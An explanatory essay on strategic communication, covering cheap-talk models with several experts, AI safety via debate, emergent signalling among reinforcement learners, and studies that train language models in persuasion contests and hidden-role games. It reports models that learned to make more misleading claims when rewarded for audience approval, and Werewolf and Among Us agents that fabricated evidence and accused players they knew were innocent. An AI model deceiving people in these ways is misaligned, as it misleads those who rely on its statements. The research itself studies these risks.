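In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn. Consulting both always helps him if their biases point in opposite directions, but never if they point in the same direction. A single round of reports never reveals everything the experts know, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can if their biases are opposed.

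If the experts report at the same time, the decision-maker can compare their reports. Suppose one expert wants the action to be 0.1 above the state and the other wants it 0.1 below. At a fully informative equilibrium, both report the state exactly and he believes them. If he instead hears 0.45 from the first and 0.40 from the second, the first may have exaggerated or the second may have understated. If he splits the difference and chooses 0.425, whichever expert lied gains by it. To deter both, he must choose at least 0.60 or at most 0.25, so he has to believe that the state is far from both reports.

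Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, considered such beliefs implausible. He showed that these equilibria disappear if there is even a tiny chance that an expert is mistaken. If experts sometimes err, the obvious explanation for conflicting reports is that one of them is right, and the receiver then chooses an action that rewards a small lie.

With two issues to decide, the receiver can avoid this problem. Battaglini's example is the United States Clean Air Act, debated in 1977. Environmentalists told Congress about health and the car industry told it about jobs, and each side mostly ignored the other's subject. In a simple version of his model, the state has two parts. The first expert wants the action on part one to be 0.2 higher than the receiver does, but agrees with the receiver about part two. For the second expert, the two parts are reversed.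 The receiver asks each expert only about the part on which they agree. Neither expert can gain by lying, because a lie would move the action on that part away from what the expert wants.

Both experts would still be honest if their biases were 20 instead of 0.2, because the size of the biases doesn't matter here. According to Battaglini (2002), the published version of the paper, full revelation is generically possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. In the general construction, the receiver lets each expert influence his action only at right angles to her own bias. This covers both parts of the state unless their biases lie along the same line. Two experts who want the action moved in exactly opposite directions are therefore the hard case, because the receiver faces a one-dimensional problem on the question they dispute.

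Exact opposition does have the advantage that the speakers can't both gain by colluding. In the example with biases of 0.2, by contrast, each honest expert loses 0.04. If both secretly agreed to add 0.1 to their reports, each would lose only 0.02, and the receiver would be worse off.

The receiver must also know the direction of each bias, and a lie combined with a true report might point to a state that can't exist. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) studied full revelation for more general sets of states. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, limited the receiver's possible actions and made him uncertain about the biases. They proved that whenever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one in which the receiver punishes small deviations only slightly.

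### Debate as a training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems in a contest of this form. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the game between them is zero-sum. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, users need only the answer, without the debate.

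The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question but give a case where it holds. Alice states how many primes are below a million and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too. Bob points to that half, Alice divides it again, and after about twenty steps they disagree about a single number. The judge can check whether that number is prime even if he couldn't count all the primes himself.

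In theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE by hearing two opposed speakers, given perfect play and enough rounds. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With one proof from a single speaker, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST's handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct label and the other for a wrong one. In one version, the lying program could win with any wrong label. In the other, it had to name its label in advance, and the honest program counted as the winner only if it beat all nine possible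 lies.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, lie left open | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player had a clear advantage, especially against a liar that couldn't change its claim. But players could not falsify pixels, only choose misleading ones. Most of the successful lies with six pixels claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels. An honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The experiment compares debate with showing the judge random pixels, so it doesn't show that debate beats a single honest adviser.

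In another version, people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice claims that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right, so her claim is informative even when nobody reveals the pixel. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally. They also note that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin is never revealed, which agrees with the calculation for the two advocates.

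### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. They call this weakness the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no fix for it.

In the counting example, Irving and colleagues assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, refuting a lie can be harder than telling one. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows Bob that it isn't prime but doesn't give him the factors, and no known method finds them quickly. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but not which, so he may choose a range about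 which she is right.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the player arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff even with limited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) say in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this result requires the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining why every part of the code works.

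Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns the size of the error if she is right about its direction and loses that amount if she is wrong.

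Suppose one of her hundred smaller claims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 99% probability of being true. If Alice says that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. She therefore gains nothing by hiding the error if she can't find it either. The rules put the burden of proof on her, much as a sceptical buyer puts it on a silent seller.

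The proof shows that a dishonest Alice can't gain much on average against a Bob who uses somewhat more computation than she does. It also shows that an honest Alice can win, provided that small changes in the probabilities of her smaller claims would not greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability and measure it with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing. A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies can meet the condition easily. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right is much less stable, with a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could mean that one step is always wrong.

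The rules therefore reject some true claims. If Alice can find only unstable ways of dividing a true claim, it loses because the rules provide no way to distinguish it from an obfuscated falsehood. The guarantees are also weaker in practice than they may sound. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument divides. With ρ = 4 and three divisions, that is 1/256, which is a weak training signal. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor that grows eightfold with each extra claim per division, so it is far too large to be practical for a division into a hundred claims, as in the example above.

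The theorem also had to be repaired because an earlier version of the paper used a faulty definition of stability. Three of the authors later corrected it, and the July 2026 revision contains the new definition and proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024, mostly with language models as debaters and judges, which showed "some positive signs" that debate leads to more accurate judgements, but those experiments don't test the new rules.

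### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, set up contests with much less favourable results. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: selling a product from its Amazon description, campaigning for a political candidate from a biography, and writing a social media post about a news article. A model wrote two messages about each item. GPT-4o mini then played twenty people with different personalities, who each read both messages, commented on them and chose the one they preferred.

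One training method fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority chose. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then checked the test messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
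|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The rates rose in five of the six cases even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts, and both rose for both models. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

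The relative increases seem larger than the absolute changes in the table. The abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. In sales, Llama's rate rose by about three pitches per thousand.

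It is also unclear whether the false claims helped the models win. In one pitch, the model trained on text feedback described a watch case as silicone, which could well attract a buyer, although the product description didn't mention the material. The same kind of training also led a model to change a reported death toll of at least 78 to 80, which looks more like carelessness than a tactic. Llama won more readers on social media while its disinformation fell. The study compares trained models with untrained ones, so some of the rise in false claims could come from fine-tuning on the models' own writing rather than from the audience's choices. The study shows that training for approval can make messages less accurate, but it gives weaker evidence that the models learned to deceive because deception helped them win.

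### Why the two contests differ

Debate and El and Zou's experiment are both zero-sum between the speakers, so competition alone doesn't explain why honesty wins in debate but declines in the experiment. In debate, the speakers can answer each other and show the judge evidence, and the judge is supposed to reward the truth. The audience in the experiment saw two separate messages without a product description, and it lost nothing by choosing a misleading message.

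A chance to reply would probably not have been enough. A rival could have written that the watch case was not silicone, but a buyer who couldn't check would have had one seller's word against another's. Evidence seems more important than the chance to reply. Much like the simulated buyers, the judge in the MNIST experiment was fixed and had no stake in the result, yet honest players usually won because every pixel was real. But that judge had learned to recognise digits correctly, whereas the buyers chose whatever appealed to them. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributes.

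The explanation may also vary with the kind of harm. Buyers who could see the product description would be able to spot an invented material. Giving voters the facts would do little about populist rhetoric, which rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign messages under text feedback, because voters may like such a message even when they know them all. The problem in that case is what voters reward. Repeating the sales task with the description visible to buyers, with and without a right of reply, would show how much of the misrepresentation depends on buyers being unable to check.

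## What reinforcement learners do when signals start without meaning

Players who reach an equilibrium would stay there, but the existence of an equilibrium doesn't show that players would reach it. One way to find out is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually chooses the actions with higher rewards more often. Researchers who study emergent communication make one such program the sender and another the receiver, give them symbols with no initial meaning, and observe whether they develop a code.

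A symbol gains a stable meaning only if both sides benefit from using it. Suppose the symbols in the guessing game are "red" and "blue", and both programs start by acting at random. By chance, "red" will coincide slightly more often with one side of the coin, say heads. A receiver that learns from its payoffs then guesses heads slightly more often after "red". If the sender is aligned, it now gets a slightly higher payoff by sending "red" for heads, so it does so more often, and the receiver responds more strongly, until the two share a code. If the sender is opposed, sending "red" for heads now lowers its payoff, so it does so less often and the link disappears or reverses.

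Neither program can literally lie, because "red" has no accepted meaning to contradict. A sender whose interests oppose the receiver's can still exploit any response the receiver has learned.

### Negotiators who had no reason to talk

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) reported an early failure in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. Two neural networks had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each network had private values for the items. They took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they had not agreed within a limit of four to ten turns, both got nothing.

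In some versions, each network saw the other's proposals. In others the proposals stayed hidden, although the accepted one still determined the split, and the networks could send each other only strings of arbitrary symbols. Selfish networks earned the value of their own share, while "prosocial" ones both earned the total. The table gives the total as a share of the maximum possible:

| Networks | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
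|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Exchanging symbols alone did not help the selfish networks, whose messages were mostly one symbol repeated. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation. They also thought it agreed with Crawford and Sobel, whom they read as ruling out communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That reading is too strong, since informative equilibria exist for any bias below a quarter of the range. Cao and colleagues also suggested that the selfish networks failed to communicate because they played each game only once and so could not punish a partner whose words didn't match its proposals.

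Angeliki Lazaridou and Marco Baroni's survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), describes similar failures among self-interested agents in social dilemmas, where individual and collective rewards conflict. Liang, Chen and colleagues found in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) that competition between two teams made the language within a team more informative, but the speaker and listener in each team shared a reward.

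Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, ran the negotiation game again and arrived at a different explanation. With no channel, the network that moved first took nearly everything, and adding symbols changed nothing. (In the original experiment, the second network had dominated without a channel, and the average rewards had been roughly equal with symbols. Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce the equal split, even with help from the original team.)

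To check whether the networks were simply failing to invent a code, the researchers replaced the symbols with a system that was much easier to learn, in which each network could show or hide each part of its real proposal. The second network tended to show its proposals, while the first hid everything. The first network was already winning against a partner that accepted offers without seeing them, so showing its offers could only leave it worse off.

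The researchers then changed how the game ended, so that a network had to make the same proposal its partner had just made instead of accepting a hidden offer. Both selfish networks now did badly without a channel and better with symbols, although learning was somewhat erratic and the total reward remained low. Each game was still a single encounter, so selfish learners don't need repetition to start communicating. In this case they needed a game in which neither side benefited from silence.

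### Two targets on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues also built a game in which they could set the degree of conflict exactly. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. The receiver's target lies at a fixed angle b from the sender's, and each player's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its own target.

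If the receiver learns nothing, each player loses 90° on average, or 180° in total. If it picks a point between the two targets, the total loss is b, the angle between the targets, so communication can reduce the players' total loss by up to 180° − b. The players want the same thing when b = 0, while at b = 180° their losses always add up to 180°, which makes the game constant-sum.

The researchers trained small neural networks at seven angles, tried 100 combinations of settings at each, and reported the one with the lowest total loss. The networks communicated less as the angle grew. From about 120° the messages carried negligible and erratic information, and at 180° they were uninformative after some early instability. Reporting the best of 100 combinations is a fair way to show that communication can emerge under conflict, but it doesn't show how often it would.

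The trend agrees with Crawford and Sobel's theory, as Noukhovitch and colleagues point out, but equilibria on a circle differ from those on a line. On a line, each interval in an informative equilibrium is longer than the previous one by four times the bias. On a circle, the last interval borders the first, so the first would also have to be longer than the last, which is impossible. Therefore, however small the conflict, there is no equilibrium in which the receiver answers different symbols with different fixed points.

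The networks' receiver gave a fixed answer to each symbol, so the information they exchanged can't have come from a settled equilibrium. The researchers report that the strategies generally kept changing while losses stayed low.

### Information that the sender would rather keep

A low total loss doesn't show who benefits. Suppose the targets are 120° apart. If the receiver picks the point halfway between them, each player loses 60°. If it picks its own target, it loses nothing and the sender loses 120°. The total is the same, but in the second case the sender does worse than the 90° it would lose by babbling.

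Noukhovitch and colleagues call the first outcome communication and the second manipulation, a distinction they take from research on signalling, where communication has to benefit both sides. Either side can manipulate the other. Here the receiver extracts information that the sender would do better to withhold. It does this without deceiving the sender, and both may understand the situation fully.

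This happened when the sender could transmit a number instead of a symbol. Total losses were lower than with symbols, but at 120° and 150° the receiver came close to its own target and usually left the sender worse off than it would have been without communication. A rational sender could have prevented this by babbling, as in the proof for zero-sum games, but a learning sender can do so only if it learns how.

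Numbers may be easier to exploit because similar targets tend to produce similar numbers, so a receiver that can read some messages can guess the rest. The researchers did not isolate the cause, and they warn against blaming numbers themselves. Another design with numerical messages produced communication that benefited both sides, and some runs with symbols ended in manipulation.

To choose between trained networks, the researchers suggest adding the squares of the two players' average losses, where lower totals are better. This favours an even split. At 120°, an even split scores 60² + 60² = 7,200, full exploitation of the sender scores 120² = 14,400, and babbling scores 90² + 90² = 16,200. The measure ranks exploitation above babbling at this angle, so a separate check that both players gain is necessary, as the researchers say.

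The same caution applies to methods that reward influence. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe work by Jaques and colleagues, who got agents to communicate in social dilemmas by rewarding them for affecting what others did. But a message can change a listener's action without benefiting the listener.

### Two learners in the advice game

Two further studies used Crawford and Sobel's own game, so their results can be set directly against the theory. Both used a simple form of Q-learning, a method in which the sender keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state θ and message m. The entry Q(θ, m) is its current estimate of what it earns by sending m in state θ. After each round the sender updates the entry it has just used:

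new Q(θ, m) = old Q(θ, m) + α · [u − old Q(θ, m)]

Here u is the payoff just received and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If α = 0.1 and the current estimate is −0.06, a payoff of −0.01 changes the estimate to −0.055.

The sender usually picks the message with the highest estimate but sometimes explores others. It chooses message m with probability proportional to exp(Q(θ, m)/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two estimates differ by 0.01, the sender picks the better message about 52% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and almost always at 0.001.

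Condorelli and Furlan let both sides learn this way. Their receiver kept a similar table for messages and actions, and the temperature of both programs fell towards zero, so exploration eventually stopped. The state took one of six equally likely values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

| Bias | What equilibrium allows | Where the learners settled |
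|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Exact reports, vaguer reports or babbling | Exact reports |
| Up to 0.1 | The same | Vaguer reports as the bias grew |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Vague reports or babbling | The most informative equilibrium or the next one down |
| Above 0.3 | Babbling only | Babbling |

The limit of 0.3 follows from the spacing of the states. As the bias grows, the last informative equilibrium to disappear is the one that separates state 0 from all the others. In it, the receiver chooses either action 0 or action 0.6, the average of the other states. In state 0 the sender wants an action equal to its bias. At a bias of 0.25, action 0 is 0.25 too low and action 0.6 is 0.35 too high, so the sender reports honestly. At 0.3 it is indifferent, and above 0.3 it would claim to be in a higher state.

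Every simulation in the main experiment settled, nearly always at or very close to an equilibrium. Starting values made no difference, and longer exploration brought the results closer to the best equilibrium. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners dropped to the second-best equilibrium mainly where the sender hardly preferred the best one. These results give some support to the usual prediction that players reach the most informative equilibrium, though the learners fell short of it even at some low biases where exact reports were possible. Unlike people, the learners didn't over-communicate, and Condorelli and Furlan conclude that simple reinforcement learning doesn't describe people well here.

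In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver ended up with less than it would have earned under babbling, while the sender earned more. This is odd because a rational receiver would have ignored the messages. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver, which could choose only from a fixed list of actions, sometimes had more than one best reply.

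### A sender that keeps exaggerating

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) have the sender learn by the same rule, but their receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds to each message with the average of the states in which the sender sends it. They have in mind a rental platform whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts. The hosts understand how the algorithm behaves, but each has too little influence on it to try to train it.

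When interests agree, this sender can't remain in a babbling equilibrium. If it happens to send one message slightly more often in a particular state, the receiver's answer to that message moves slightly towards that state, and the higher payoff reinforces the habit. Calvano and colleagues proved that, with 21 states, any outcome the sender settles on captures at least 98% of the possible gain from communication. Their simulations fell just short of full revelation, even when the sender started out fully honest. Because the sender sometimes sends a message at random, the receiver shifts its answers towards the middle, and a sender in an extreme state then gains by claiming an even more extreme one.

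By contrast, Calvano and colleagues proved that a biased sender never settles on any equilibrium if the bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states and exploration becomes rare but never stops.

The trouble comes from messages that an equilibrium doesn't need. With a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium has only two meanings, "low" and "high", so a sender with 21 messages has many more than it needs. Suppose it leaves one of them unused. The sender then sends that message only when exploring at random, equally often in every state, so the receiver answers it with 0.5. In state 0.4 the sender wants exactly 0.5, but "high" gets it about 0.65. Through exploration, the sender finds that the spare message gives a better payoff in that state and starts to use it.

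Using the spare messages as synonyms, such as two words for "high", doesn't last either. If the sender happens to use one of them in slightly higher states, the receiver answers it with a slightly higher action. The sender then prefers that word in the higher states and the other in the lower ones, so the two gradually come to mean different things.

Calvano and colleagues simulated what happens instead at biases of 0.1 and 0.2. The highest states share one or a few messages. Below them, nearly every state has its own message at any given moment, but the assignment keeps changing:

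1. In each of these states, the sender learns to use the message of a higher state, because it wants a higher action.
2. The receiver lowers its answer to that message, and the sender in the higher state moves on to another message further up.
3. The message that once stood for the lowest state falls out of use, so the receiver again answers it with 0.5.
4. The sender adopts it in states near the middle, and the process continues.

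The researchers call this pattern an escalator. The sender constantly exaggerates but gains little from it, because the receiver always interprets a message according to its current use. The messages are so precise that both players do better on average than in the best equilibrium. The sender benefits too because, as in the original game, it does worse with vague messages than it would with exact reports.

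### Why one study settles and the other does not

The sender's learning rule is nearly the same in both studies, so the difference must come from something else, possibly exploration. Condorelli and Furlan's programs eventually stop exploring. After that, the receiver gets no new evidence about an unused message, so its answer to that message stops changing. If that answer doesn't tempt the sender in any state, the equilibrium survives. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the sender never stops exploring, which keeps the receiver's answer to every unused message near 0.5, and that answer tempts the sender in some states.

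How fast the receiver learns probably matters too. In the first study, both tables change gradually, so each program is adapting to another that is also changing. In the second, the receiver adjusts at once. Calvano and colleagues proved that their results also hold for a receiver that merely learns much faster than the sender. They suspect that a slower receiver would get less information, because the sender would be exploiting habits that the receiver was already giving up. They also think the cycles might widen or collapse into babbling.

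No experiment has yet separated these two causes. The studies also differ in the number of states, with 6 in the main simulations of one and 21 in those of the other. Pairing a receiver that always responds optimally with a sender whose exploration fades completely would show whether exploration alone keeps the escalator moving.

Reducing exploration more slowly brought Condorelli and Furlan's learners closer to the best equilibrium. In Calvano and colleagues' study, it helped an aligned sender find full revelation but left a biased sender with a worse cycle. A designer who doesn't know whether the program's interests match the user's therefore can't assume that more exploration is better.

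### Endless pursuit between opponents

Players whose strategies never settle into an equilibrium can transmit information even when their interests are strictly opposed. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that Elliott Wagner proved this in 2012 for a zero-sum signalling game. His result is consistent with the proof that communication between opponents is useless, because that proof applies only to equilibrium.

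The guessing game with an opposed sender shows how both can be true. Suppose each side keeps its habit until it has lost for long enough to change it:

| Phase | Sender | Receiver | Who wins | Who changes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the truth | Follows the message | Receiver | Sender |
| 2 | Lies | Follows the message | Sender | Receiver |
| 3 | Lies | Does the opposite | Receiver | Sender |
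| 4 | Tells the truth | Does the opposite | Sender | Receiver |

After the fourth phase the receiver goes back to following the message, and the cycle starts again. In every phase the message gives a full bit of information to anyone who knows the sender's current habit, but none to someone who knows only the long-run average, because the message is true half the time.

If the phases are equally long, each player wins half the rounds, as under babbling. Otherwise, the player that adapts faster wins more rounds in the long run. If the receiver needs 100 rounds to change its habit and the sender needs 300, the phases that the receiver wins last three times as long, so it wins 75% of the rounds. If the speeds are reversed, the sender wins 75%. The slower player could protect itself by choosing at random, but a simple learner may not discover this. Lying and truth-telling work equally well for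 the sender when the receiver has just settled on the wrong response.

Real learners shift gradually, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. As in the negotiation and circle experiments, though, a player that learns poorly can lose more than it has to in theory.

### What changes when words already have meanings

Language models skip the hardest stage of these experiments, because two models that negotiate in English already share words like "red" and don't have to invent them. The early negotiators' silence is therefore weak evidence about whether selfish language models would communicate. But the reason Noukhovitch and colleagues found for that silence could apply to any capable negotiator, since a player that does better when its partner is ignorant has an incentive to stay silent in any language.

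A shared language also leads the listener to trust a sender that hasn't earned it. When symbols start without meaning, the listener has no reason to believe an opposed sender, and if it begins to, the sender has a reason to change its code. But if the listener already takes "heads" to mean heads, a lie succeeds in the first round and the sender is rewarded for it. As with credulous people, how long lying keeps working depends on whether the listener learns from its losses.

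Calvano and colleagues also tried versions of their game with a natural vocabulary, in which each message literally names one state. They either penalised the sender slightly for departing from the literal meaning or assumed that some receivers take messages at face value. The same patterns returned, and learning favoured the natural vocabulary over arbitrary codes. The researchers see this as good for inexperienced users, who would find the messages easier to understand. But the paper gives no figures for these versions, so it isn't clear how much naive receivers lose when the sender exaggerates. In the earlier model of a stock analyst, it was the naive listeners who lost out.

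Another reason for caution is that these learners differ from language models. A Q-learning sender stores a separate estimate for each state, so learning to exaggerate in state 0.4 has no direct effect on the message it sends in state 0.8. A language model uses the same network for every answer, so a reward for one false statement could make it more or less honest elsewhere. Condorelli and Furlan end by asking whether learners with natural language would transmit more information or less, and whether they could deceive people more easily. Experiments with meaningless symbols can't settle either question, because their listeners don't start out trusting the messages.

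## Language models trained in games that reward lying

Language models that play Werewolf can lie from their first game, and the villagers have a reason to listen. Theory suggests that a model rewarded for winning as a werewolf should learn to deceive, and that deception should keep earning reward even if the villagers learn too.

Four recent studies trained language models in hidden-role games. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a simplified Among Us in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Werewolf in *Multi-agent KTO*. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) covered several games in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, as did He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*.

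| Study | What earns reward | Do the opponents learn? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Winning, and moving crewmates' beliefs towards the truth (crewmates) or away from it (imposters) | Yes | Wins |
| Ye and colleagues | Sound moves, and speeches that fit the facts and don't attract votes | No | Wins and opponents' mistakes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Winning or, in separate tasks, steering votes | No | Wins and votes |
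| He and colleagues | Winning | Not in the main run | Wins and lies |

Only the last of these studies counted lies. The other three can show that a deceiving team won more often or misled more voters, but not that it lied more.

### Paying for a change of mind

Sarkar and colleagues built a version of Among Us in which four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the imposter, who tries to kill them first. When a crewmate reports a body, each player speaks twice, then everybody votes.

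Between messages, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for, and records the probability it gives to each player. These answers don't affect the game, but they supply two training signals. For listening, each crewmate learns to give the true imposter a higher probability. For speaking, a crewmate earns the change in B, the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter:

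speaking reward = B after the message − B before it

If three crewmates each go from 30% to 45% sure of the truth, B rises from 0.9 to 1.35 and the speaker gets a reward of 0.45. An imposter gets the same reward with the sign reversed, so it gains by making the crewmates less sure, which comes close to rewarding deception itself.

The researchers trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Crewmates trained with signals for both listening and speaking won about twice as often as those that learned only from the game's rewards. Most of this gain came from better listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The researchers then trained each side in turn against earlier versions of the other, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The imposters accused other players in return and imitated the way crewmates talked. Crewmates who had not seen the murder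 sometimes supported the imposters. Untrained imposters did some of this too, and without a count of lies, it isn't clear how much of it came from training.

Sarkar and colleagues report that the crewmates also lied, often making up evidence to get enough votes against the real imposter. Lying could raise a crewmate's speaking reward, which depends on whether listeners move towards the right answer and not on whether the message is true. A crewmate that correctly suspects Green can get as much reward for inventing a sighting of Green near the body as for reporting a real one. Unlike the aligned sender in the guessing game, a crewmate may have true evidence that is too weak to persuade anyone.

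When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes avoided having to decide whom to trust by staying silent and voting out the imposter, the only player who spoke. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter that knew the convention. The researchers prevented the convention from forming by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed.

### Training on votes

Ye and colleagues trained a language model to play nine-player Werewolf, in which some villagers have special powers. The Seer can check whether a player is a werewolf, the Witch can save or poison a player, and the Guard can protect one. The model first imitated 331 games that experienced players had annotated with their reasoning. It then played against a pool of other models and learned from individual moves that the researchers' rules marked as good or bad.

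A speech counted as bad if the other players then voted the speaker out. GPT-4o also checked speeches for contradictions with the events of the game. Training on these labels should push a werewolf toward lies that the other players believe and that don't contradict those events.

The trained model won an average of 61% of its games against a range of models. Against experienced human players, it won five games out of ten as the villagers and seven out of ten as the werewolves. The researchers judged how well its werewolves deceived by looking at the mistakes of GPT-4o villagers. These villagers made more mistakes against the trained model than against a version trained only by imitation: they abstained more often, their Seer found fewer werewolves, their Witch poisoned more villagers, and their Guard protected more werewolves.

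Werewolves could cause all these mistakes either by lying better or by killing the best-informed villagers early. Wins are just as ambiguous. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Survival* that a poor player can win thanks to strong teammates, and that a werewolf can stay hidden by echoing the villagers while contributing little.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring deception itself. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf escapes the vote. The researchers had a model play the Minion, choose another player as a target and talk to the group. The model earned reward when the others voted for its target and not for the Werewolf. During training, the target's share of the votes rose for all five models, by between 2.1% (Qwen3-4B) and 28.7% (DeepSeek-7B). Four separate runs with Qwen2.5-7B all improved, by 7.0% to 26.3%.

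The Minion knows its target is innocent, so it has misdirected any vote it wins for that target. However, the researchers didn't check what the Minion said to get those votes. The paper is also unfinished, since one curve from another experiment is still a placeholder.

### Training on wins alone

Rewarding only the final result worked less well for Zhang and colleagues, who trained one player at a time in six games against fixed models. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38. A win depends on what the other players do, so it is weak evidence of which of one player's statements helped.

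The clearest exception was the Assassin in Avalon. The Assassin's team, the evil side, can still win after losing the rest of the game if he identifies Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. A model that always played this role improved steadily while saying less and less. It briefly agreed with others during the discussions and concentrated on the final guess. It learned to win by working out what other players knew, not by misleading them, so lying isn't always the best way to earn reward, even for a player on the deceiving team.

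He and colleagues had more success rewarding wins alone. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated winning moves by stronger models. It then played one seat at a time, beside frozen teammates, against the larger Gemma-3-27B. The researchers dealt the same roles eight times and rewarded each attempt by comparing it with the other seven. The model's win rate on the three training games rose from 57% after imitation to 81%. Starting from competent play and repeating the same deal may have made it easier to tell which moves helped, but neither study isolates the reason.

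### Fewer false facts, more false accusations

The six games that He and colleagues used for testing each have a hidden side, such as the werewolves or a spy. Another language model, which knew every player's role and private information but not the stage of training, labelled the hidden players' speeches:

| Share of hidden players' speeches | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 training steps | After 240 |
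|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player known to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States a known falsehood about the game | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tells a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

An accusation is also a lie if the accuser knows it is false. The record of the game can show that a player lied about how somebody voted, but not that a player's suspicions were insincere. He and colleagues conclude that training on wins changed how the hidden players deceived rather than how much. The three rates add up to 44% before training and 50% at the end, which is not a large rise, though the sum is only a rough guide because one speech can fall into several categories. Reputation had a similar effect on people in Tergiman and Villeval's market experiment.

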